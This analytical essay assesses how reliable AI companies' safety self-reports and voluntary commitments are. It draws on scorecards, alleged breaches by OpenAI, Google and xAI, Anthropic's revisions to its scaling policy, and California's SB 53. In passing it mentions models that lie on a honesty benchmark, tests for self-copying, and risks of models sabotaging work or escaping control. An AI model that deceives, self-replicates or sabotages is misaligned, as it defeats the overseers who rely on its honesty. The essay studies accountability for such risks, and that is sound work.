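Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a passage of the original text. For example, they split the promise to protect model weights into three questions: whether a company keeps the weights in a suitably secure environment, has a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

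A company received a point if it had published enough by the end of 2024 to show that it had done what the question asked, and nothing otherwise. Wang and colleagues used only material that the companies had deliberately released, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them independently scored every company on every question and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%. The whole team then discussed the rest.

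According to the abstract by Wang and colleagues in the conference proceedings, companies earned 52% of the points on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, with 13%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

These averages are less exact than they look. Another version of the paper gives an overall average of 53%, and its tables put the average for model weights at 23%. The second difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in the text and full marks in the tables. With only 16 companies, a mistake in one company's score can move an average by six points.

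A zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work but published nothing about it. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this and pointed out that only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly. A company could therefore have kept its promise to protect its weights and still scored zero. Security is a fairly good reason not to publish details about that protection, but for each of the three points, at least one company had published enough to earn it, so the others could probably have disclosed something without much danger. Some of the companies also develop few models of their own, so a low score for protecting weights means little for them.

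The scoring could also be generous. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, including eight that made no models that produce either. The average among the other eight was 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although they noted that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

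More direct evidence comes from companies' own published accounts of how they were meeting the commitments. At least eight companies had published one, and Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with them. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information with governments and other companies by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for public reporting, but thought that sharing information meant telling governments and other companies something that wasn't already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems.

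In both cases the company had done what it described, and the dispute was over whether that was what it had promised. The wording of the White House commitments made such disputes likely. In Transformer's 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. He said that even a bounty programme that excluded many problems with a company's models arguably complied.

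Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI's programme fell short because it excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues, using evidence up to the end of that year, gave OpenAI full marks for the same commitment. OpenAI may have changed the programme in between, or the assessors may have interpreted the promise differently. The two assessments agreed more closely about testing. Stein-Perlman said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether a model could copy itself, which the commitments specifically mention, and Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had covered every risk on the list. Meta told Transformer that it did test for autonomous hacking, which is arguably a precursor to self-copying.

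### Two newer indices

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers, and seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

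Besides the companies' own publications, the institute used press reports, work by other research groups and the models' results on outside safety benchmarks. It also sent the companies 35 questions, and five of the nine answered: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Still, it preferred primary sources from the companies when available. It acknowledged that it could not verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it called a significant limitation.

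The grades partly reflect the institute's own views about what a responsible company should do. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company could keep all its promises and still lose marks on both. The experts also marked companies down for weakening their promises, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with that finding. But weakening a promise is different from misreporting whether it was kept.

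In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) measured only how much 13 companies disclose about their models. They asked 100 questions on subjects such as training data, energy use and how often a company enforces its usage policy. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Wan and colleagues asked 13 companies to write reports on their own practices, and seven did, according to Stanford CRFM's web page *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. They used AI agents to help search for information and reviewed it by hand. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, and Wan and colleagues thought this showed how much the scores depend on a company's effort.

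The average had been 58 a year earlier, so disclosure seems to have worsened, though the two averages aren't strictly comparable. Wan and colleagues had changed many of the questions and added some companies that disclose very little. A few changes are clearer. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training in 2024, but not in 2025.

| | Wang and colleagues | Future of Life Institute | Wan and colleagues |
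|---|---|---|---|
| What they score | White House commitments | Safety practices | Disclosure |
| Companies | 16 | 9 | 13 |
| Main evidence | Companies' publications | Companies' publications, a survey, press reports and outside benchmarks | Reports that companies or researchers compiled |
| Lowest and highest scores | 13% and 83% | F and C+ | 14 and 95 out of 100 |

The transparency index measures how much companies disclose for others to check, not how safe their models are. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish test results for their flagship models, but often without enough detail for others to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model may score well on questions that were in its training data, so a company could report the score accurately and still give readers the wrong idea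 of what the model can do.

### The problem with scoring disclosures

Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, announces that only 20 of its employees can reach its model weights. Based on the announcement, a researcher gives Tarn a point for restricting access. A journalist then reports that independent researchers gave Tarn a good score for security. The announcement and the article both depend on Tarn's word, though they seem to be two sources, and if the announcement were false, the score would be wrong too.

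This circularity matters less for some commitments than others. If a company promised to publish a report on its model's limitations, the published report is evidence that it kept the promise, but if it promised to guard against insider threats, announcing a programme to do so is only a claim. Wang and colleagues gave one point in either case, so OpenAI's 83% includes both promises they could see OpenAI had kept and promises OpenAI only said it had kept.

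Scoring disclosures also gives companies an incentive to disclose more. In the 2024 transparency index, companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions, which let readers check more claims. But a company can raise its score this way without changing anything except what it publishes.

The scorecards are also not independent of one another. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the transparency index, and the study borrowed its method from an earlier edition of the index. The Future of Life Institute used research that Stein-Perlman had collected for AI Lab Watch, his site about developers' safety practices. All three might therefore give a company a good score because they relied on the same self-report, or a bad one because they missed the same evidence.

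### What OpenAI's safeguards were supposed to cover

Critics of the GPT-5.3-Codex release relied mostly on facts that OpenAI had published. According to Fortune (2026), the disputed commitment concerns safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment (use by OpenAI's own staff).

In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that readers could miss its intended condition that the model also have long-range autonomy. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use for five months, but the monitoring system reviewed the model's activity after the fact, so it could not stop harm as it happened.

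The Midas Project alleged a breach and also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with California's safety law.

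OpenAI's reading is possible, but OpenAI applied a different standard to each capability. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level in cybersecurity, but treated the model as High because it could not rule that out. It also had no robust test for autonomy, but treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, it might have had to apply the safeguards. A company can reasonably be more cautious about one danger than another, but OpenAI did not explain the difference in the card.

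The timing also weakens OpenAI's case, because it published its explanation on the day it announced the model, when it already needed the narrower reading. An internal memo from several months earlier showing that OpenAI interpreted the rule the same way then would be much better evidence of what it had always meant. Without one, outsiders can be fairly sure what OpenAI did, because it disclosed most of that against its own interest, but not whether it kept its commitment.

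### Google's answers about Deep Think

In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google commits to re-evaluating a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The version of Deep Think it released on 12 February 2026 scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson said Google had also carried out additional evaluations. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, and alleged that customers had used an unannounced model for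 seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

The timing makes the allegation plausible but doesn't prove it. Google could have been finishing a new model while it improved the old one's reasoning. A reasoning mode also uses more computation on each problem than the ordinary model, which could explain part of the gap in scores. The Midas Project's account is the only detailed one, and the group has an interest in showing that voluntary rules don't work.

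Even so, the first answer was poor. The test under Google's own rule was whether performance had materially increased, and a score that more than doubled suggests that it had, regardless of the underlying model. If the second answer is true, Google might have kept its promise, since the passage Gallagher quotes commits the company to evaluating a model but doesn't mention publishing the results. Google could have largely settled the matter by publishing when it ran the evaluations and which model it tested.

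### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's rule left less room for argument about its meaning. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post from AI Lab Watch, the post's author quotes the company's condition for releasing a system: "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". The condition appeared in the Risk Management Framework that xAI published on 20 August 2025. About a week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, and reported in its model card that the model had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%.

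xAI did not directly acknowledge a breach. It explained in the card, which *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* also quotes, that it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant, and that the results therefore "do not currently pose serious concerns". The model was also less capable than Grok 4 in areas that could be dangerous. Gallagher objects that a coding model working on its own may present more risk of losing control, not less. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported the release as a violation and cited xAI's own documents.

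As quoted, the framework's condition for release contains no exception for coding models. If xAI wanted one, it could have written it into the framework before the release. A defender of xAI could point to the framework's opening, which makes the whole document sound optional by introducing thresholds that xAI "may utilize" to manage safety (xAI, 2025), but the condition for release was much more definite.

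This is the strongest of the three allegations, even though xAI may have reported the score accurately. The company told the public that its model lied more often than the company's own limit allowed, and released it anyway. The score is credible because xAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. The Midas Project, AI Lab Watch and Drew corroborate the breach less than three separate investigations would, since all of them could have found it by comparing two xAI documents.

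According to Gallagher, xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. In Gujarat, a cluster of readings just below the legal limit was a sign that auditors had invented them. One narrow pass is much weaker evidence of invention, and xAI might have trained the model until it met the requirement. MASK is a public test, so outsiders could repeat it. AI Lab Watch made the more basic criticism that the test has almost nothing to do with the kind of deception that could lead to a catastrophe, in which case even an honest pass would give little reassurance.

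xAI has since made a broader claim about itself. In a new framework dated 31 December 2025, xAI (2025) stated that the document complies with California's AI safety law. This is self-attestation, and it covers what the document contains. Whether the company follows the document is a separate question, and the earlier release is a reason not to take that for granted.

### Two older cases

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. Less than a year later, both team leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to the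 promised share.

The allegation is credible because Leike was in a position to know, though he was leaving after disagreeing with the company's leadership. It is difficult to prove because OpenAI never published how much computing power the 20% referred to or when the team would receive it. With a four-year deadline, the company could also have planned to provide most of it later. OpenAI could have answered the critics by publishing the total and the amount it had used so far. Unlike the scores in a system card, these numbers might have been commercially sensitive, but a percentage would have revealed much less.

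In the other case, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for approval from a safety board that the two companies ran jointly. Microsoft denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had and that the board had not approved them beforehand.

Microsoft's denial is the clearest case here of a company publicly denying something that turned out to be true. The spokesperson may well have believed it, since people in one part of a large company often don't know what another part has tested, but readers who relied on it would have been wrong either way. The approval rule was an internal safety agreement, so outsiders could not have found the breach by comparing public documents, and it took a former employee to raise it. Microsoft's later admission is good evidence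 because it hurt the company's safety record and contradicted its earlier denial.

### A sincere mistake

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations, which it had believed were isolated from the outside world, had reached real organisations. If asked a month earlier, the company would presumably have said, sincerely, that those tests were isolated.

Asking the company "How did you check that nothing could get out, and when did you last try?" might have exposed the mistake before anything went wrong. If the company had never tried, an honest reply would have revealed that. A company can answer "Are your tests isolated?" by describing how it designed them, without giving evidence that the design worked.

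The disclosure is quite credible, because no competitor would want to make the same announcement about itself. It may have been less voluntary than it seems, since the organisations could have discovered the failure themselves and made it public. The company's willingness to report the failure makes its other admissions somewhat more credible, but the failure itself is a reason to be more cautious about its assurances.

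### Commitments that companies kept

Outsiders have confirmed that many developers kept the promise they made in Seoul to publish a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists frameworks published by 12 developers. Ten of the 16 original signatories are among them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

Some of the ten published late. xAI released only a partial draft in February 2025 and a fuller version six months later. The six signatories missing from METR's list are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now called Z.ai). In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai to publish a full framework.

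Companies also appear to have kept some of their promises about outside testing. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI named two government bodies, one American and one British, that had tested the model before release. It reported that the British body, the AI Security Institute, had developed a universal jailbreak in only about ten hours. Either agency could have publicly contradicted OpenAI, and the company is unlikely to have invented such an embarrassing result. Its account is therefore much better evidence of outside testing than a statement that unnamed experts had tested the model.

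All 16 companies in the White House study had also published something about what their models could do, as they had promised. Wang and colleagues pointed out that companies have a commercial incentive to do this anyway, because customers want to know what they are buying. The promises that outsiders can most easily confirm tend to be about publishing something or giving a named partner access, and some of these require very little from the company. Developers may also have kept many harder promises, such as limiting who can access their model weights, but there is much less public evidence either way.

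### Why the known cases are a biased sample

The broken promises above don't show that developers usually break their word, because watchdogs and journalists look for violations. A company that finishes a safety review on time rarely makes the news. The Midas Project tracks changes to companies' policies and violations of them, so its list would look bad even if most companies kept most of their promises.

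Many violations probably never become public. Outsiders can find a violation only if they know the rule and can see what the company did, or if someone inside tells them. Employees may keep quiet because they fear for their jobs or have signed agreements not to criticise the company. Investigators such as METR can see more when a company gives them access, but they have examined only a small part of what developers do.

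These biases can push an estimate in either direction. Suppose developers have made 100 commitments, kept 80 and broken 20. Outsiders discover 5 of the broken ones and confirm 4 of the kept ones. A reader who looks only at these nine cases will think developers break 56% of their commitments. If she instead counts every commitment not known to be broken as kept, she will think they break only 5%. She could not work out the true figure, 20%, from the public record.

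The record is also unfair to companies that disclose more. xAI got caught because it set a numerical limit and then published a score above it. If it had promised only to take honesty seriously, or had not published the score, critics would have had much less evidence. OpenAI's detailed system card exposed the company in the same way. DeepSeek has no published safety framework, so nobody can accuse it of breaking one, yet the Future of Life Institute gave it an even lower overall score than xAI.

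## What is a promise worth if the company can rewrite it?

xAI could have avoided breaching its limit on lying by raising the limit the day before it released Grok Code Fast 1. Any developer can amend a safety framework that it wrote itself, so a reader has to ask whether the company means a promise, and then whether it will still want to keep it once that becomes expensive.

A company can make a promise sincerely and still be unlikely to keep it. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that Tarn honestly intends to stop training if its next model is too dangerous. She thinks a sincere company would stop only 30% of the time, because its rivals would carry on, and that an insincere one never would. She therefore puts the chance that Tarn would stop at 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%. Becoming certain of Tarn's sincerity would raise her estimate to only 30%. But if she remained 90% sure and Tarn made the promise so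 hard to withdraw that a sincere company would keep it 60% of the time, her estimate would double to 54%.

### Plans and habits in court

American courts accept a stated intention as evidence of what someone later did. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1892 decision in *Mutual Life v. Hillmon*. Sallie Hillmon claimed her husband John's life insurance after his travelling companion reported shooting him by accident in Kansas. The insurers suspected fraud and argued that the body was Frederick Walters's. They had letters in which Walters told his sister and his fiancée that he was about to leave Wichita with a man called Hillmon.

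The Court held that the jury should hear the letters because someone who plans a journey is more likely to make it than someone who doesn't. It did not treat the letters as proof that their writer went. Federal Rule 803(3) now makes a hearsay exception for statements of a person's "motive, intent, or plan". When Congress considered the rule, the House Judiciary Committee wrote that such a statement should be evidence only of the speaker's own future conduct, not anyone else's.

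Walters was writing to his family about a trip he expected to make within days, whereas a developer that promises to pause is writing for customers, regulators and recruits about a model that may be years away. Whether the developer keeps its promise may also depend on what its rivals do, and its own intentions are not evidence of what they intend.

Rule 406, which covers habits, lets a court use an organisation's routine practice as evidence that it did the same thing on a particular occasion, even if there was no eyewitness. The drafting committee's notes emphasise that the behaviour should be consistent across enough instances. "Anthropic has published its last six reports on time" would be evidence of routine practice. Rule 404 generally stops a party from arguing that someone acted carefully on one occasion because they are a careful person, and "Anthropic cares about safety" is an argument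 of that kind.

A company's past practice is usually a better basis for prediction than its promises because the company has already kept it up through deadlines, staff changes and pressure from competitors. But past practice is only a guide to similar situations. If Tarn has run the same safety tests before 12 launches, it will probably run them before the 13th, but those launches are little evidence of whether it would cancel the 13th if the results were bad.

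### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more dangerous models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models outgrew the company's ability to follow the safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes a firmer description, in which Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

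The commitments always had an exception. In the first version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor causing a global catastrophe. In the second, it might do so if another developer had passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that this made all the commitments conditional in principle. But the exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the pause to be binding.

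The dates and changes below come mainly from the version history that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website.

| Version | In force from | A notable change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Undertakes to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Widens the exception for rivals, and extends the testing interval from three months to six |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
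| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the general undertaking to pause, and adds regular risk reports and public goals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | States that Anthropic remains free to pause if it chooses |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets an oversight trust approve the choice of outside reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

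Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) followed on 8 July.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 24 February 2026, made the largest change. It separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Several of the hardest requirements became recommendations, including security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

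Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, but it decides whether either has arisen. The first is when it has developed a model that could double the pace of AI progress and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It will then hold back until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. Anthropic will then delay if necessary to match them.

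In return, Anthropic gives readers more to check. It promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and the riskier ones it uses internally, and to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets targets for security and other safety work. Anthropic describes these targets as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". About once a year, a third party is to review whether the company followed its main procedures. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards.

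Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change in a *TIME* interview, which Futurism quotes. He said it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that stopping wouldn't help anyone. He denied that the change was a U-turn. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that tests had often failed to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation.

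Futurism was suspicious of the timing. On the day of the announcement, the US defence secretary reportedly threatened to cut Anthropic off unless it relaxed its limits on military use. But if Karnofsky's account is right, work on revising the policy had begun long before then.

### The pressure to find nothing

Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea for these policies, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would reach the next major thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require defences against state-backed hackers at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build them in time without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something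 about as drastic.

Declaring that a model had crossed one of those thresholds could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company", and he thought the public would have gained little. This created the pressure he described, and he felt similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments, but he wished it weren't in that position.

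The admission and the reassurance should be weighed separately, like the parts of Harris's confession. Karnofsky was in a position to feel the pressure, and few companies would want to publicize it. The admission wasn't entirely against his interest, though, because it was one of his main arguments for the rewrite. The reassurance is weaker evidence, since he had advised on how the company applied the policy and was defending his employer.

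Some of Anthropic's conduct supports Karnofsky. The company activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, and nine months later, by his account, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company determined to find no risk would probably have waited. But Anthropic could adopt those safeguards and stay in business, while the pressure he described was about thresholds that could have stopped the business.

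A harder case came on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, when Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. That threshold was lower than the ones that worried Karnofsky. Anthropic conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on judgments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The decision may well have been right, but when a case is this close, it is hard to tell whether the company judged it honestly or chose the convenient answer.

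A strict promise can make a self-report less reliable. Suppose a developer reports that a model is below its danger threshold for 95% of harmless models and 10% of dangerous ones. A reassuring report is then 9.5 times as likely for a harmless model as for a dangerous one. If the developer promises to halt for a year whenever a model crosses the threshold, pressure to avoid the halt might raise the 10% to 40%, and the ratio would fall to about 2.4. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate Karnofsky's argument that it will be easier to write honest Risk Reports when a bad finding doesn't trigger a pause.

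His argument is reasonable, but dropping the pause removes only some of the pressure, because customers and investors would still prefer good news. Anthropic could also have kept the pause and let an outsider decide when a model had crossed the threshold.

### The statement of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released the "MisAnthropic Statement". It had at least 80 signatories according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and more than 1,000 according to the Center's later *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They alleged that it had undercut its own safety pledges and lobbied for rules that served its interests, and that it was racing to build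 self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control.

*'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), a report in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, describes the February revision as central to the accusation that Anthropic is not a safe AI company. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that a company can't convincingly present itself as safe while weakening its earlier commitments.

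Anyone can check the allegation about pledges by comparing versions of the policy, and it is accurate about the pause. The allegation about lobbying is more contested. Exame notes that Anthropic sought changes to SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without formally endorsing it. In 2025 the company supported SB 53. Neither allegation shows that Anthropic's models are unsafe, and the statement included no technical tests of them.

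The number of signatures adds little to this evidence, because most signatories presumably relied on the same public documents. Some also had interests of their own, including a co-founder of xAI, a competitor. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who did not sign, thought the text was too strong. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic's leaders provide most of the funding for AI safety groups, and that this discourages them from criticising the company. If so, the groups' silence is weak evidence that they approve of the company.

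Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked for comment. Its published defence, from February, is that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This explains why it withdrew the promise but doesn't address the complaint that the company had benefited from people believing that promise.

Mint reports that in its filing for the share sale, Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, which may give the company a competitive advantage. A company that raises money on such a prospect has more to lose by pausing.

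### Candour, or a promise that never bound?

Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy can be read as a sign of honesty. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi considered it "higher integrity" to break commitments officially now than silently later. Williams and Freund wrote that Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception when the time came, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the third option, partly because the second would have tempted the company to argue that each new model added little risk. Anthropic also made the change before it reached the relevant thresholds, when it could have waited until the week of a launch.

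Others concluded that the promise had never bound the company. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter objected that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment at any time. The commenter added that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Replying to similar complaints, Karnofsky said there was probably some truth in them, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. In his own post, he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding.

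Gallagher quotes two other critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who had already argued in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They based their forecast on what investors and suppliers of computing power would tolerate, so it didn't depend on whether Anthropic was sincere.

Revising the policy openly is some evidence that Anthropic was honest in February 2026, but it is also strong evidence that the 2023 promise did little to constrain the company. Karnofsky came close to conceding the second point when he wrote that he did not believe any leading AI company would significantly slow down on its own because of a policy like this. If he was right, the original promise was poor evidence of what Anthropic would do, even if everyone who wrote it meant it.

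By its own account, Anthropic never reached the point where the policy required a pause, so the promise was never tested. Its record on smaller promises is more informative. It built the ASL-3 safeguards, which were expensive, and it has kept a Responsible Scaling Officer and a channel for anonymous reports through several rewrites. It also adjusted rules that had become awkward. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it doubled the interval between tests. In May 2025, the month it activated the safeguards, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard.

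Anthropic gave technical reasons for these changes, and some are persuasive. Testing every three months, for example, had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. Still, the pattern suggests that Anthropic will do costly safety work if it can keep competing, and will revise a rule that would prevent it from competing. Given that record, readers can be fairly confident that the next Risk Report will appear on time, but much less confident that its contents would ever stop a launch.

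### What makes a promise harder to take back

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to do this only if it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, to acknowledge the change publicly, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. A release is much easier to see than the trigger in Anthropic's second version, whose exception could apply when a rival was merely on track to pass a threshold, something outsiders would struggle to verify. But OpenAI still judges whether the conditions are met, and its leadership can also rewrite the exception.

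Such an exception weakens a promise but makes it easier to interpret. A reader can roughly guess how likely a rival is to release a dangerous system. She has much less to go on if the unstated condition is that the leadership hasn't changed its mind.

A required notice period would also help readers. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may publish a change on the day it takes effect, so it could in principle relax a rule the same day it launches a model. If it had to give 90 days' notice, readers would know which rules applied to any model due within three months, and critics would have time to object.

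A published change log lets outsiders build a record of how a company changes its policy, though it doesn't stop the company from changing it. Anthropic's is better than most critics would expect, with dated copies of the policy and marked-up comparisons for several versions. But for version 3.0, the biggest change, the version history lists no such comparison, and the entry in the policy's change log is two sentences long, with a link to a blog post. Williams and Freund found that radiological and nuclear risks had disappeared from the policy's categories without explanation.

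A promise would be considerably more credible if changing it required outside consent. Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's safety policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent group that can elect most of the board, but the policy does not give the trust a veto. If weakening a safeguard required the trust's agreement, the company's executives would have to persuade people with less to gain from a launch. Version 3.2 of the policy gave the trust this kind of power over a smaller matter, the choice of outside reviewers.

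Withdrawing a promise can also lose a company trust, but for Anthropic the loss was evidently bearable. Nine months after dropping its best-known promise, it raised more than $81 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, though it might have raised more if it had kept the promise. Karnofsky thinks embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews are still a strong incentive to meet the new goals. That is plausible for a goal such as better record-keeping, which a team can reach with effort, but these would be a small deterrent to a company facing a pause that could cost it billions.

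A company can give itself a financial reason to keep a promise. For example, Tarn could promise its business customers a refund if it weakened a named safeguard during their contracts. Readers could then believe the promise a little more for every customer who signed, without having to judge Tarn's character. A law can also give a company a reason to keep its promise, provided that the law covers the document containing the promise and not only a separate one written for regulators.

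## Do penalties for false statements make self-reports more reliable?

A legal penalty gives a company a reason to avoid false statements. How strong that reason is depends on how much the company would gain by lying and how likely it is to get caught. Economists usually assume that a lie stops paying when

chance of getting caught × penalty > gain from the lie

Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, would earn an extra $50 million by falsely claiming to have finished a safety review, and there is a 10% chance that a regulator would find out. A $1 million fine would cost Tarn only $100,000 on average, so the fine would have to exceed $500 million to make lying unprofitable. If a whistleblower or inspector raised the chance of discovery to 80%, a fine above $62.5 million would be enough. This calculation leaves out Tarn's conscience and reputation, so it probably overstates how often companies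 lie, but it helps compare laws.

### What the new AI laws require

California's SB 53 makes developers liable for breaking safety rules they write themselves. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Each time it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. This summary can appear in a system card.

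The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

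SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, and whether a large developer follows its framework. The law excuses such a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". A company that sincerely believed its tests were isolated, but had never checked, might meet the first condition and fail the second. The law can therefore punish careless mistakes as well as lies, which gives companies a reason to check claims before publishing them.

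California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A California State Assembly committee analysis records that legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. The law counts a developer as large only if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, so $1 million is less than 18 hours' revenue for any large developer.

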